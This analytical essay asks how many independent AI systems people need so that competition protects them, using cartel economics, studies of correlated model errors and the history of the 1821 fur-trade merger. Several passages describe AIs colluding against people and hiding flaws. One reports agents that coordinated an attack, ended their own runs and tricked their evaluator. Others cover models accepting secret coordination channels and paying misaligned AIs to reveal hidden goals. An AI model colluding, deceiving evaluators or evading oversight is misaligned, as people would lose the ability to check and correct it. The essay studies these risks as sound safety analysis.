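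People's ability to judge an accusation may matter more than what they can pay. Records could prove that an AI stole a copy of itself. But if two AIs accuse each other of hiding flaws in research that no person fully understands, as in the scenario with Elara-3, people might not know which to believe.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, tentatively conclude that several AIs would be safer for people than one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If a single AI defeats the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. With many AIs, about a tenth would be on people's side. Even if most weren't, people might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small countries do. The main danger is a long war between AIs that kills people as bystanders.

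Their argument weakens if the other nine tenths of the AIs unite. Suppose ten AIs have 9.8 votes each and people have 2. If nine of the AIs form a bloc, it has 88.2 votes, while people and the one friendly AI have 11.8 together. The friendly AI then has no more power over the outcome than the people it wants to help.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model whether a second AI would survive. They assume that the first powerful AI attacks any rival as soon as it can. The first AI ends up alone if its attack takes less time than the second AI's delay in getting started plus the time the second AI needs to build a defense. If an attack takes six days and a defense takes three, the second AI survives only if it starts less than three days behind. Their basic model does not let the AIs bargain. If AIs can bargain, a second AI that is further behind might survive by joining the first. People would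 then be dealing with two AIs on the same side.

### Paying the first AI to inform

People could encourage two AIs to betray a pact by rewarding only the first to reveal it, which would also give each a reason to hurry. Suppose the pact has a 40% chance of success, and each AI would get 50 units if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. If A is sure that B will stay silent, staying in the pact is worth 20 units to A, so the reward has to be more than 20. But if A thinks there's an even chance that B will inform first, staying silent is worth only 10, and a reward of 11 is enough.

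Competition authorities use this method against cartels. In the United States, only the first company to confess to a price-fixing cartel can avoid criminal charges. After the Justice Department made the offer more generous and predictable in 1993, applications rose from about one a year to about one a month.

More confessions don't prove that there are fewer cartels. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), the economist Nathan Miller found that the number of cartels American authorities discovered rose around the time the leniency policy changed, then fell below its earlier level. That's what one would expect if the policy first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. But the remaining cartels could also have become better at hiding, since nobody can count the ones that authorities never find.

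*Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment on cartels. Fines alone led to fewer cartels but higher prices, because participants used the fines to punish partners who cheated. Leniency for informers prevented more cartels, but those that still formed were more stable. When informers also received a reward, prices fell to the competitive level. This suggests that people should reward an AI for informing on other AIs, not just promise to spare it from punishment.

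The theory of programs that read each other also suggests giving AIs a private way to report a pact, so that rivals can't tell an informer from a loyal partner. If AIs can see in advance which of them would inform, they can leave that AI out of the pact or act against it first.

Rewards also give an AI a reason to lie, either by accusing an innocent rival or by setting up a fake conspiracy in order to reveal it. A company that confesses to price-fixing can hand over emails and name witnesses, but an AI's evidence might be records that it could have altered. People should therefore mainly reward evidence they can check, such as an exploitable security hole or a hidden signal that makes one AI approve another's bad work.

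### Deals with early AIs

Redwood Research proposes paying early misaligned AIs to help against later, more dangerous ones. These early AIs might reveal their own hidden goals or explain the signals that copies use to collude.

An early AI that refuses the deal has to hope that a later one takes over and then helps it. Redwood Research considers three ways this could happen and doubts all of them. The later AI might share the early one's goals, but this is unlikely, and developers could make it even less likely by changing the training data between generations. The later AI might reward the early one for its help, but the two can't agree on terms in advance. Or the early AI could shape its successor's goals, but it would have to do so without anyone noticing and succeed where its own developer failed.

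People and an early AI could both gain a lot from a deal. Suppose a later AI has a 40% chance of taking over, and the early AI's help would cut that to 20%. If all future resources are worth 100 units to people, the help is worth 20 to them. If the early AI values its chance of a reward from its successors at 1, any share of resources worth between 1 and 20 makes both sides better off. The numbers are invented, but the gap explains why Redwood Research thinks that even an AI that wants a lot of resources might agree.

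Redwood Research compares the early AI to someone in a besieged city who considers opening the gates in the hope that the attackers will reward him, though it calls the analogy "potentially dubious". Such traitors have had mixed success. The city might have to pay off many potential traitors, whereas an AI company might need to pay only one AI or a few.

An early AI takes a risk by starting to negotiate, because people will remember what it reveals, while it will probably forget the conversation. It may also not think of proposing a deal. Redwood Research proposes that companies regularly ask their AIs whether they want a deal, and promise compensation to any that admit to hidden goals.

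Redwood Research expects trustees to hold most of an AI's payment until people can check what the AI did. This gives the AI a stake in people staying in control, because they can't pay it otherwise.

People would have to make the offer early. Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects improve drastically once it can do all the work of AI research. After that, people would have to offer it much more.

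### What AI agents have done so far

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many of OpenAI's agents had coordinated in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. Duclaux and colleagues note that some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, which made no sense for them individually. But these agents came from one developer and shared the goal of tricking the system that was evaluating them, so they were more like one party than rivals making a pact. The incident is good evidence that AI agents can organize on a large scale without permission, but only weak evidence that AIs with conflicting goals would.

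Experiments with competing agents are closer to the case of rival AIs. Most of the language models that Zeng and Rudzicz tested accepted secret ways to coordinate with a partner, and Cahyono's pairs of agents often returned to collusion after he replaced one agent with a different model. Those agents stood to gain a few points in a game, and nobody offered them a reward for exposing their partner.

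There is also a little evidence that AIs will make deals with people. Claude 3 Opus usually accepted the chance to object openly, although offering it money made no difference. A closer test of the alliance argument would let models from different developers plot against the experimenters and offer a real payment to the first model that reported the plot.

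## How many independent AI systems are enough

How many independent AIs people need depends on what people want from them. Paying the first AI to report a plot works only if at least one AI decides for itself whether to report it. Competition for workers also requires AIs that make their own decisions.

In the isolated town where every extra 10 cents on the daily wage attracts one more worker, a single employer hired 100 people at $10. Suppose instead that two equal employers have 50 workers each at that wage. If one of them hires another person, it pays that person $10.10 and gives its own 50 workers a 10-cent raise, while the other employer pays for the remaining 50 raises. The new worker costs the hiring employer $15.10 and produces $20, so both employers keep hiring until the town has 133 workers earning $13.33.

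The elasticity of labor supply in this town, ε, is 1, so with n equal employers, workers get n/(n + 1) of what they produce. That is 50% with one employer, 67% with two, 80% with four and 91% with ten. For other values of ε the share is nε/(1 + nε), so the number of employers workers need depends on how easily they can get by without working for any of them. Workers get 90% when nε is 9, which takes three employers if ε is 3, nine if ε is 1, and 45 if ε is 0.2, as it might be if AIs controlled most of the food and land.

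The table compares the town with two earlier examples, the bidding between equal AIs and the shops that any AI can block.

| Number of AIs | AIs choose how many people to hire: workers' share of what they produce | AIs bid for one deal: people's share of the gains | Every AI can block a shop: shopkeepers' gains, compared with free permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 67% | 100% | 11% |
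| 4 | 80% | 100% | 4% |
| 10 | 91% | 100% | 1% |

Two AIs are enough when they are equally strong and bid openly, though an extra bidder still helps if people don't know the AIs' bidding limits. Ten may be too few when the AIs hire thousands of workers, and one is best when people need permission from every AI. These figures assume the AIs don't collude.

### Doctors and tire dealers in small towns

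Real markets give some idea of how quickly competition grows as firms enter. In *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, Bresnahan and Reiss (1991) counted the doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tire dealers in 202 isolated American towns, most of them in the West and each at least 20 miles from the nearest town of 1,000 people.

Bresnahan and Reiss had little data on prices or costs, so they looked at how many customers the firms needed. Suppose one dentist needs a town of 2,000 people to stay in business. Four dentists who all charged what a monopolist would could stay in business in a town of 8,000. If competition halved the profit from each customer, they would need 16,000. The more the number of customers needed per firm rises when another firm enters, the more that entry has cut the profit from each customer.

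The table shows how many times as many customers per firm a town needed after each arrival as it had needed before.

| Trade | Second firm | Third firm | Fourth firm | Fifth firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.56 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| Dentists | 1.51 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Druggists | 1.68 | 1.55 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Plumbers | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| Tire dealers | 1.32 | 1.24 | 1.07 | 1.11 |

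By these estimates, the second firm cut profit per customer by 24% to 40% in every trade except plumbing. The third firm had a large effect on druggists and a smaller one on the others, and further firms made little difference. The estimates assume that later firms have the same fixed costs as the first, which Bresnahan and Reiss's own tests rejected for every trade except plumbing. Their main estimates drop this assumption, and Ellison, in the MIT lecture slides *Entry*, interprets them as a 40% to 50% fall in profit per customer when the second firm enters. Some of that fall could reflect later firms' higher costs rather than tougher competition.

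A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that a market is competitive, because profit per customer also stays the same if each newcomer joins a cartel. So the plumbers may have competed from the start or not at all.

Bresnahan and Reiss checked their results by phoning tire dealers for prices. Allowing for brand and quality, tires cost about 8% less in towns with five dealers than in towns with one. Prices were about the same with three, four or five dealers, but another 20% lower around San Jose, a large urban market. So the first few rivals can bring most of the price drop in a small town and still leave prices well above those in a big city.

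The number of local firms mattered much less when customers could go elsewhere. In the most isolated towns, it took 1.93 times as many people per doctor to support two doctors as to support one. In a sample that included towns close to others, the ratio was only 1.05, presumably because patients could already drive to another doctor. People who bargain with AIs would have a similar alternative if the economy could still run without AIs.

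New-car dealers didn't fit the pattern, since the fourth dealer needed many more customers than the third. The fourth dealer was typically the second in town to sell General Motors cars. Bresnahan and Reiss think two dealers with such similar products compete especially hard. Two similar AIs could also be each other's toughest rivals, as long as they decide separately.

### When a few become many

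Rivals can also stop competing more easily when there are few of them. Selten's *A simple model of imperfect competition* (1973) works out when firms that choose how much to produce would agree to limit their output. It derives from the firms' own interests, rather than assuming, that a small group would cooperate and a large one wouldn't. The dividing line in the model is five firms, so four are few enough to cooperate and six are too many.

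A simplified calculation shows why the threshold is there. Suppose the price is 1 minus the firms' total output and production costs nothing. If all n firms join an agreement, they earn 0.25 in total. If one firm stays out and the others limit their output to maximize their joint profit, the outsider earns 0.0625, because it benefits from their restraint without cutting its own output as much. Each member's share of the full agreement is 0.125 with two firms, 0.0625 with four and 0.05 with five, so with five or more firms, each would earn more as the outsider.

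When people play firms in laboratory experiments, the change seems to come a little earlier. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports, in its review of earlier work, that Huck and colleagues (2004) found more collusion with two firms than with four. Comparisons of two firms with three gave weaker results. Fonseca and colleagues (2018) found that collusion rose as the number of firms fell from six to four, and again from four to two. In all of these experiments, the firms chose how much to produce.

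Four firms may not settle into collusion even when they have a long time to learn it. Short experiments can miss collusion that develops slowly. In an earlier experiment, markets that looked very competitive for the first 25 to 50 periods slowly became collusive over 1,200. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth got the same result with two firms. With four firms, no market became permanently collusive, and average output stayed above the level that ordinary competition among four firms predicts.

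In theory, four firms that care moderately about the future could collude, so the hard part is probably reaching an understanding without talking. Language models may be better at this than student subjects. Keppo and colleagues' pricing agents colluded most in groups of three and still colluded somewhat in groups of five. It would be risky to assume that four AIs are enough to prevent collusion because four people are.

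European merger decisions show where regulators expect tacit collusion. *Tacit collusion, firm asymmetries and numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2010) examines 2,425 merger reports that the European Commission published between 1990 and 2004. The Commission seriously considered tacit collusion in only 62 of these mergers, which affected 386 markets. It intervened in 44 of those markets to prevent collusion, and in another 74 because a single firm would have become dominant.

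The Commission feared tacit collusion only where a merger would leave two large firms, except in one merger of British holiday companies that would have left three. The two were usually of similar size. If one was much larger, the Commission worried about that firm's power instead. Davies and colleagues could predict 80% of the decisions using only the two largest firms' combined market share and the ratio between their shares. The 80% excludes markets where the Commission had ruled out harm for other reasons, most often because new firms could easily enter or buyers had enough power to protect themselves.

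This evidence reflects the Commission's beliefs about where tacit collusion happens, which may be wrong. Davies and colleagues also point out that cartels with explicit agreements often have many more members, of very different sizes. So three or four AIs may not be enough if they can talk to each other in private.

When two firms had a common shareholder, or sometimes just an arrangement such as swapping petrol supplies, the Commission counted them as one. People would have to count AIs the same way, and some of the links between them would be harder to see than a shareholding.

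### Models that make the same mistakes

Similar training can make AI systems from different companies alike, and researchers measure this by checking whether the models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

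Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but the difference was only 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When one model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Someone who chose Writer's model to avoid depending on Google's would have gained almost no independence.

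Models also made similar errors in more recent work on narrower tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so when the majority was wrong, another model usually had the right answer. But a user who didn't know the law couldn't have told which model to believe.

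Under a standard statistical formula, n systems with an average correlation of ρ provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent ones. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models labeled software with a correlation of about 0.52, so they were equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation would never bring the total to two, because the formula levels off at 1/ρ, or about 1.9. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent judges.

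In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At that correlation, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The models are now old, and part of the correlation comes from how Spiro measured it, since two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would make identical errors without having anything else in common.

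Similarity is also easy to overstate when models write freely. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines a claim that language models all give much the same answers to open-ended questions. The original test counted answers that expressed different ideas as similar 20% to 32% of the time, because they responded to the same prompt. It counted the models' answers as similar two to three times as often, so some real similarity may remain, but the paper leaves that question open.

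### Thinking alike and bidding alike

None of these studies measured how AIs bargain. Two models could make all the same mistakes about Colombian law and still compete fiercely for the same workers, like the two General Motors dealers. How much correlated errors matter therefore depends on what people need the second AI for. They are a serious problem if people want it to check the first one's claims or uncover its hidden flaws.

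Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers had ranked applicants independently and at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model instead, about 20% got none. By that measure, the 20 employers gave applicants about as many chances as five or six independent ones. Some of the agreement among the employers is legitimate, since they all had the same job to fill and some applicants suited it better than others.

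Agreement among models can also help the applicants they all rate highly, who get several offers to choose from. Peng and Garg argue, in theoretical work cited by Kim and colleagues, that applicants may even benefit on average when employers all use the same model. AI systems that rate people similarly would compete hard for some and leave others with nobody to bargain with.

AIs' beliefs about how similar they are may matter as much as their actual similarity. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents received a score for how similar they were to their opponent in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents typically betrayed each other, but cooperated more as the score rose. If the same happened in a labor market, two AIs might stop outbidding each other once they learned that they had similar training, so people who want them to compete would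 have a reason not to tell them.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that two copies of a single model tended to choose the same action in games that rewarded matching, but often failed in games where they had to choose different actions. Copies that couldn't communicate might therefore manage to offer every worker the same low wage but fail to divide the workers between them, with one hiring only in the north of a town and the other only in the south. The pattern was less reliable with more players or more possible actions, and may partly be due to differences between the services that ran the models.

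### Which AIs to count

Kim and colleagues mention a leaderboard with over 2,000 AI models, while Spiro puts the number of major models that people rely on at three to five. Many of the others are variants of a shared base model or are much less capable, so the number of available models is a poor guide to how many rivals would bid for people's cooperation.

Suppose a town could deal with 12 AI systems. Six are versions of one model, and a single company decides what all of them offer, so they count as one, which leaves seven. Two of those are too weak to put much pressure on the strongest AI to improve its offer, which leaves five. Another can already do without people and won't make an offer, which leaves four. Two of those four belong to companies with the same controlling shareholder, so the town has only three independent systems competing to deal with it.

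These tests can conflict. A rival has to be about as strong as the best AI to push up the best AI's offer, but Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate models also make the most similar errors. A town that chose the three strongest AIs might get good bids for its work but poor warnings about the risks. It could ask a weaker but very different system to check the contract, since an adviser doesn't need to outbid anyone.

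The town would struggle to judge from a company's description of its product whether the AI decides independently of its competitors and is willing to deal. It could put a small contract out to sealed bids and see whether any AI improves on the usual offer. If none does, the town won't know whether they are colluding or can't offer more. A better offer would be good evidence of at least one real rival, although an AI might bid generously on a small contract to win a larger one later.

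If the small-town evidence carries over, three rival AIs are probably enough to provide most of the wage benefit of competition, but they leave little margin for a merger. If one bought another, the town would have two large AIs. If those two were similar in strength, this would be the kind of market in which the European Commission most often expected tacit collusion.

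## The fur trade before and after the 1821 merger

In 1821 the two companies that bought most of the furs in what is now western and northern Canada merged. Indigenous trappers who had been able to sell to either company now had one buyer, until American traders brought competition back to the southern districts. Researchers can therefore compare the same trade with competition, without it, and with it again. Trappers left few written accounts, so most of the evidence comes from the companies' books and letters.

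The English Crown chartered the Hudson's Bay Company in 1670. For about a century its traders mostly waited at posts on the shore of Hudson Bay for Indigenous people, often middlemen, to bring them furs. French traders went inland instead. After Britain took over New France in 1763, merchants from Montreal replaced the French, and in 1783–84 some of them founded the North West Company.

### How trappers and traders set a price

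The Hudson's Bay Company set prices in made beaver, a unit worth one prime beaver pelt. According to the economic historians Carlos and Lewis, the official price at York Factory, the company's largest post, was seven made beaver for a blanket and four for a gallon of brandy. Three marten skins counted as one made beaver, so a blanket officially cost 21 marten skins.

In practice, trappers paid more than the official rates. Ray (1975), in *The Early Hudson's Bay Company Account Books as Sources for Historical Research*, explains that the trader in charge of each post set his own unofficial rates and haggled over them. Indigenous traders often asked for "full measure", meaning the official rate, but the company traders' books always showed a surplus, called the overplus. For example, if a post took in furs officially worth 12,000 made beaver and gave out goods officially worth 8,000, the overplus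 was 4,000 and the trappers had received two thirds of the official rate. The directors in London used the overplus to judge their traders. They temporarily removed Richard Norton from command of Fort Churchill and told him his overplus was too small.

The traders also gave presents to Indigenous leaders and their followers, and historians disagree about what the exchange meant to those who took part. *The Indian and the Fur Trade*, a review of the literature, describes Abraham Rotstein's argument that tribes treated the trade as part of the politics of security. If so, a better price might not have brought in more furs. Carlos and Lewis found that as fur prices rose in the mid-1700s, the total harvest in the region grew and trappers spent a larger share of their income on luxuries. This contradicts another common view, that trappers wanted a fixed amount of European goods and would work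 less if prices rose. People may have cared about alliances too, but they clearly responded to prices.

Trappers also had a good fallback if they refused to trade. Carlos and Lewis estimate that hunting, gathering, preparing food and other traditional work took up at least 75% to 80% of people's labor, so a family that refused a bad price could still eat. But guns and kettles had changed how people got their food, so refusing to trade became harder over time.

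### What a French rival did to the price

Carlos and Lewis built an index of how much trappers received in European goods for their furs. At Fort Albany, the index stayed close to 70 from 1713 to 1731, then rose to 81 in 1732, when the French trader la Vérendrye entered the region. At York Factory, it had settled at about 70 by 1724 and jumped in 1738, the year la Vérendrye opened a post in the area that supplied York Factory. Prices at both posts then kept rising.

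Carlos and Lewis attribute the increases to French competition and to higher fur prices in Europe. Their figures suggest that higher European prices did little without competition. In London a beaver pelt sold for an average of 5.3 shillings from 1713 to 1722 and 7.4 shillings from 1723 to 1731, about 40% more, yet trappers at Fort Albany got no noticeable increase. When their price rose in 1732, the London price was 7.1 shillings, slightly below its recent average. Two posts are a small sample, and the company may have been slow to adjust, but at both posts the price paid to trappers rose when a competitor arrived.

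Carlos and Lewis cite a 1978 book on the early trade by Arthur Ray and Donald Freeman, who describe how Indigenous traders played the English and French off against each other. The traders later did the same with the Hudson's Bay and North West companies. Carlos and Lewis's price series ends in 1770, so it doesn't cover that rivalry.

### What the rivalry cost

Higher prices led trappers to kill too many beaver. To estimate the damage, Carlos and Lewis used a standard formula in which a population of X animals grows by aX − bX² a year, where a is the fastest possible growth rate and b reflects how many animals the land can support. If a region can support 100,000 beaver and a is 0.3, a population of 50,000 grows by 7,500 a year, which is the largest harvest trappers can take every year without shrinking the population. A population of 25,000 grows by only 5,625. The company's records suggest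 that after the 1730s beaver numbers fell to roughly half the level that allows the largest harvest, which lowers the sustainable harvest by a quarter whatever the value of a. Fort Albany took in about 19,000 beaver pelts a year between 1700 and 1720, but only 3,600 in 1770.

Carlos and Lewis think trappers didn't limit how many beaver they killed partly because of their rules about sharing. Outsiders couldn't take furs for trade on another group's land, but they could kill beaver there for food, so a hunter who spared an animal might lose it to someone else. These rules protected people from starvation, and they varied from place to place. *Wildlife Management of the Indians and the HBC* quotes the trader Daniel Harmon, who wrote that among the Beaver and Sekanni peoples each family's hunting territory had boundaries as well known as those between farms.

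Alcohol was a small part of the trade at first. York Factory traded 494 gallons of brandy and other spirits in 1740, enough for at most ten small drinks for each Indigenous adult in the region that year. Competition later increased the trade in alcohol. The North West Company traded an average of about 14,400 gallons of liquor a year from 1802 to 1804, when it was competing with the breakaway XY Company. The average fell to about 10,700 after the two united.

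Carlos (1981) argues in *The Causes and Origins of the North American Fur Trade Rivalry* that the two remaining companies competed only passively at first. The Napoleonic Wars then cut demand for furs, and a financial crisis in 1809–10 pushed the Hudson's Bay Company into competing aggressively. It granted land at Red River, near modern Winnipeg, to Lord Selkirk for a colony. The colony lay across the North West Company's supply route for pemmican, a food made from dried buffalo meat and fat, and in 1814 the colony's governor banned pemmican exports.

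The Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, supplied much of this food. On June 19, 1816, a Métis party carrying pemmican to the North West Company met the colony's new governor, Robert Semple, and his men at Seven Oaks. Semple and about 20 others on his side died in the fight. Selkirk's men later captured Fort William, the North West Company's inland headquarters, and the company lost two years' trade as a result. Elsewhere, the rivals hired thugs, kidnapped people and collected furs that trappers owed to the other company.

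### Why the companies didn't settle sooner

Both companies would have gained by ending the fight earlier, and they held talks in 1804–06 and again in 1815. Carlos and Hoffman (1986), in *The North American Fur Trade*, studied the companies' letters and concluded that the merger eventually gave them the largest joint profit available, but that much of the possible gain had already been lost because the animals were depleted. They blame incomplete information, firm bargaining positions that caused talks to collapse, disputes over legal rights, and changes in the environment. The companies also kept preparing to compete while they talked. In 1815 the Hudson's Bay Company was negotiating to leave the rich Athabasca district to its rival, but had already sent an expedition there.

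Nye (1988), in *Game Theory and the North American Fur Trade*, objects that incomplete information can't explain such a long delay. If talks fail because each side asks for too much, both should learn from the failure to ask for less. He compares this to a strike, in which workers eventually learn that a company can't afford higher wages. This is a good objection to the idea that the companies were simply working out each other's limits, but they may have learned slowly because the Hudson's Bay Company's posts sent their accounts to London only once a year.

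By 1816 the two rivals had absorbed or ruined eleven other partnerships and were close to ruin themselves, according to an old official yearbook republished by Statistics Canada. Disease and famine returned to the Prairies in 1818. OpenTextBC's *The New HBC and the New Nation to 1860* describes the merger as partly "an act of desperation".

Innis gives the terms of the merger in *The Fur Trade in Canada*, first published in 1930. The joint stock was £250,000, of which the Hudson's Bay Company owned £150,000 and the North West Company's leaders owned the rest. The merged firm kept the Hudson's Bay Company's name, but 32 of its first 53 senior traders came from the North West Company. The British government also gave it a 21-year exclusive right to trade with Indigenous people in the territory outside its original charter. The trappers had no say in the merger or in the grant of this right.

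### One buyer

George Simpson was governor after the merger. An unsigned letter of May 1822, which Innis implies Simpson wrote, recommended ruling Indigenous people "with a rod of Iron" by making them feel their dependence on the company. It proposed that traders in the northern woods refuse credit, even for ammunition, until people went back to trapping. The writer thought this wouldn't work on the plains, because people there "can live independent of us". They had buffalo, and the writer expected that within a year without trade they would be using bows and spears again. The company had the same goals for both groups and planned to treat them differently only because one could do without it.

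The company closed posts and dismissed many of its men. One later writer estimated that the rivals had together employed three times as many men as the trade needed. Pay also fell. Boat steersmen on the Mackenzie River transport route earned £22 in 1825 and £16 in 1833.

The evidence about the prices trappers received is less clear. Innis reports that the official rates changed little and that the company later lowered the price of goods as manufactured products became cheaper. The historian Theodore Binnema, quoted in the Daily Kos article *Indians 101*, says the company offered a smaller range of goods and "drove a harder bargain". Both could be right, since the official rates had never determined what trappers received.

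The company kept a large share of the value where it had no rival. James Anderson, who ran the Mackenzie River district, calculated that from 1850 to 1853 each made beaver of fur cost the company about 7 shillings and 11 pence, including expenses, and sold for 14 shillings and 11 pence. The trappers, the shippers and the company's employees therefore got about 53% of the final price between them, and the company kept 47%. John McLean, a former trader, estimated that the district produced furs worth £12,000 a year in return for supplies worth £1,200, but he had quarrelled with Simpson, and his figure for supplies probably leaves out transport. According to Wishart, the company's shareholders never earned less than 10% a year between 1825 and 1860.

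The company continued to give gifts and credit, on its own terms. Simpson estimated that gifts made up 20% of the goods sent out for trade. From 1826 many posts gave each trapper a fixed amount of credit, which he repaid in furs. This system locked trappers in, because they had to spend what they earned at the post where they sold. eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century* points out that with cash they could have looked for better prices.

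Trappers could push back against the company. Odber (2012) used the journals of Nipigon House, a post north of Lake Superior, to study the Anishinabe who lived nearby. Many of them sharply reduced their trapping, bought only a few kinds of goods and concentrated on feeding themselves, rather than becoming more dependent on the company. In 1823, when the company was closing posts on the Peace River, Indigenous people killed its men at St. John. When the company refused to buy beaver, people kept hunting the animals and made the skins into clothing.

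The monopoly eased some of the harm that rivalry had caused. *The Hudson's Bay Company's Monopoly* credits it with reducing violence and the use of alcohol in trade. From 1847 to 1857 the company imported an average of 4,911 gallons of spirits a year into its Hudson Bay territory. Two thirds went to the Red River settlement, and the rest to employees and Indigenous people. The North West Company alone had used much more in its trade, though the territories weren't identical.

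A single buyer also had a reason to protect the beaver, since an animal left alive this year would still be the company's to buy next year. In 1830 the company limited ten northern districts to a combined 12,670 beaver a year. In 1841 it ordered many posts to halve their purchases. If hunters killed no beaver, it offered them goods worth ten made beaver for every nine they brought in smaller furs. The company called the shortage alarming, and the stricter order suggests that the 1830 limit had failed. Feit (2007) describes a beaver-restocking experiment in the mid-1800s in which the company's leaders at first misunderstood how beaver populations worked, and Northern Algonquian people helped them learn.

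### Districts with American traders nearby

After 1821 some districts still had a second buyer, so it is possible to compare trappers who worked for the same company at the same time. In 1839, when muskrats were selling badly in England, the company set the price at 12 muskrats per made beaver across its Northern department. At Red River, where it had competition, the price was 10. A trapper with 120 muskrats could get 12 made beaver's worth of goods at Red River and 10 elsewhere, a difference of 20%.

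Prices for other furs differed far more between the companies. Innis gives the following figures from evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry in 1857. The table converts shillings to dollars at about $4.86 to the pound.

| Fur | American Fur Company | Hudson's Bay Company | American price as a multiple of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | $3.25 | 6 shillings ($1.46) | 2.2 |
| Otter | $3.50 | 6 shillings ($1.46) | 2.4 |
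| Fisher | $2.00 | 2 shillings ($0.49) | 4.1 |
| Silver fox | $15.00 | 10 shillings ($2.43) | 6.2 |

Competition probably explains only part of this gap. The Americans had cheaper transport, and the two companies may not have been buying in the same places. But the Hudson's Bay Company raised the prices it paid where rivals were close, so at least some of the difference came from a lack of competition elsewhere.

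The company also tried to get rid of the competition through explicit collusion. From 1833 it paid the American Fur Company £300 a year to withdraw from Red River and two neighboring districts, and in 1840 the two firms agreed to act together against a third. The annual payment was small compared with the £12,000 worth of furs a year that Anderson's district alone had to protect from a similar rival.

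The company also tried to leave nothing for a rival to buy. Its conservation rules of 1833 exempted districts "exposed to opposition", because a beaver spared there might go to an American. In the Snake River Basin, south of the Columbia River, Simpson set out to create what historians call a "fur desert". According to the University of Washington, the company trapped as many animals as it could so that Americans would have no reason to come, and it decimated the beaver. A nearby rival could therefore raise the price of furs but also leave local people with fewer animals to sell.

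Innis found that profits from districts without competition offset losses in districts with it, so trappers in the monopoly districts helped to pay for the contest. An AI system that faced no competition for some groups of people could likewise use its profits from them to outbid a rival for other groups until the rival gave up.

### The end of the monopoly at Red River

Red River was the hardest place to keep competitors out. The company had sent its surplus workers and their families there after the merger, and many were Métis who hunted buffalo, knew the trade and lived near the border. The company ordered a stop to small independent traders in 1822, but had to keep repeating the effort. In the 1840s an American trader, Norman Kittson, was buying furs at Pembina, just south of the border. By 1847 settlers were selling large numbers of buffalo robes in St. Paul, Minnesota, for $3.50 each.

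In May 1849 the company prosecuted Pierre-Guillaume Sayer and three other Métis for trading furs illegally. A few hundred armed Métis gathered around the courthouse. The jury found Sayer guilty but recommended mercy because he had believed he was free to trade, and the court didn't punish him. The company dropped the other cases. It still had a legal monopoly, but the crowd took the result to mean that trade was free, and afterward the company couldn't enforce its rights at Red River. The Métis had a buyer across the border and were willing to act together, and neither would probably have been enough alone.

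Competition then spread north. Independent traders reached Norway House, an important inland post, in 1859, and Cumberland House by 1862. At Norway House the company doubled the price it paid for marten and raised boatmen's wages to match those at Red River.

Better routes to the south gave trappers another buyer, but they also let the company bypass the Red River freighters, who carried its goods by boat. When the freighters agreed in 1859 to demand much higher rates, the company sent its freight through St. Paul instead, and the freighters lost the work.

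### Fur companies and AI systems

The fur companies never learned to do without trappers. In 1826 the Hudson's Bay Company sent its own expedition to trap in the Snake country, at a cost of 13 shillings and 4 pence per made beaver. Anderson's furs, which Indigenous people had trapped, cost about 40% less. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different regions and decades, but it suggests the most the company would have paid for furs before sending its own men. That maximum didn't fall year after year, whereas an AI system's would if it kept getting better at replacing people.

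Demand for a particular fur could collapse, though. The price of beaver fell from about 30 shillings a pound in 1837 to 7 or 8 shillings in 1854, as silk hats replaced beaver ones. Trappers could switch to marten, muskrat or fox, which buyers still wanted. People whose work an AI no longer needed could similarly offer something else, such as information or legal consent, but an AI improving at everything might stop needing several kinds of cooperation at once.

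The company also valued the land mainly for its animals. Some of its officers worried that teaching Indigenous people to farm would hurt the fur trade, so they had a reason to leave people's way of life alone. An AI system that wanted land for power plants and data centers would have no such reason, and the people living there might lose the ability to refuse a deal and support themselves. Trade can weaken that ability even when nobody takes the land. The plains peoples' independence depended on buffalo, which hunters were also killing for the company's pemmican and the American robe market. By the early 1860s the herds had moved away from several of the company's forts, and food was short there almost every winter.

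AI systems might also reach a deal much faster than the fur companies did. The two companies took 17 years from their first talks to merge, while their accounts crossed the ocean once a year and each misjudged the other. Trappers got higher prices for much of that time because their buyers couldn't agree on terms. AI systems could exchange offers within seconds and might be able to inspect each other's code. If they could agree quickly, people would have much less time to benefit from the competition between them.
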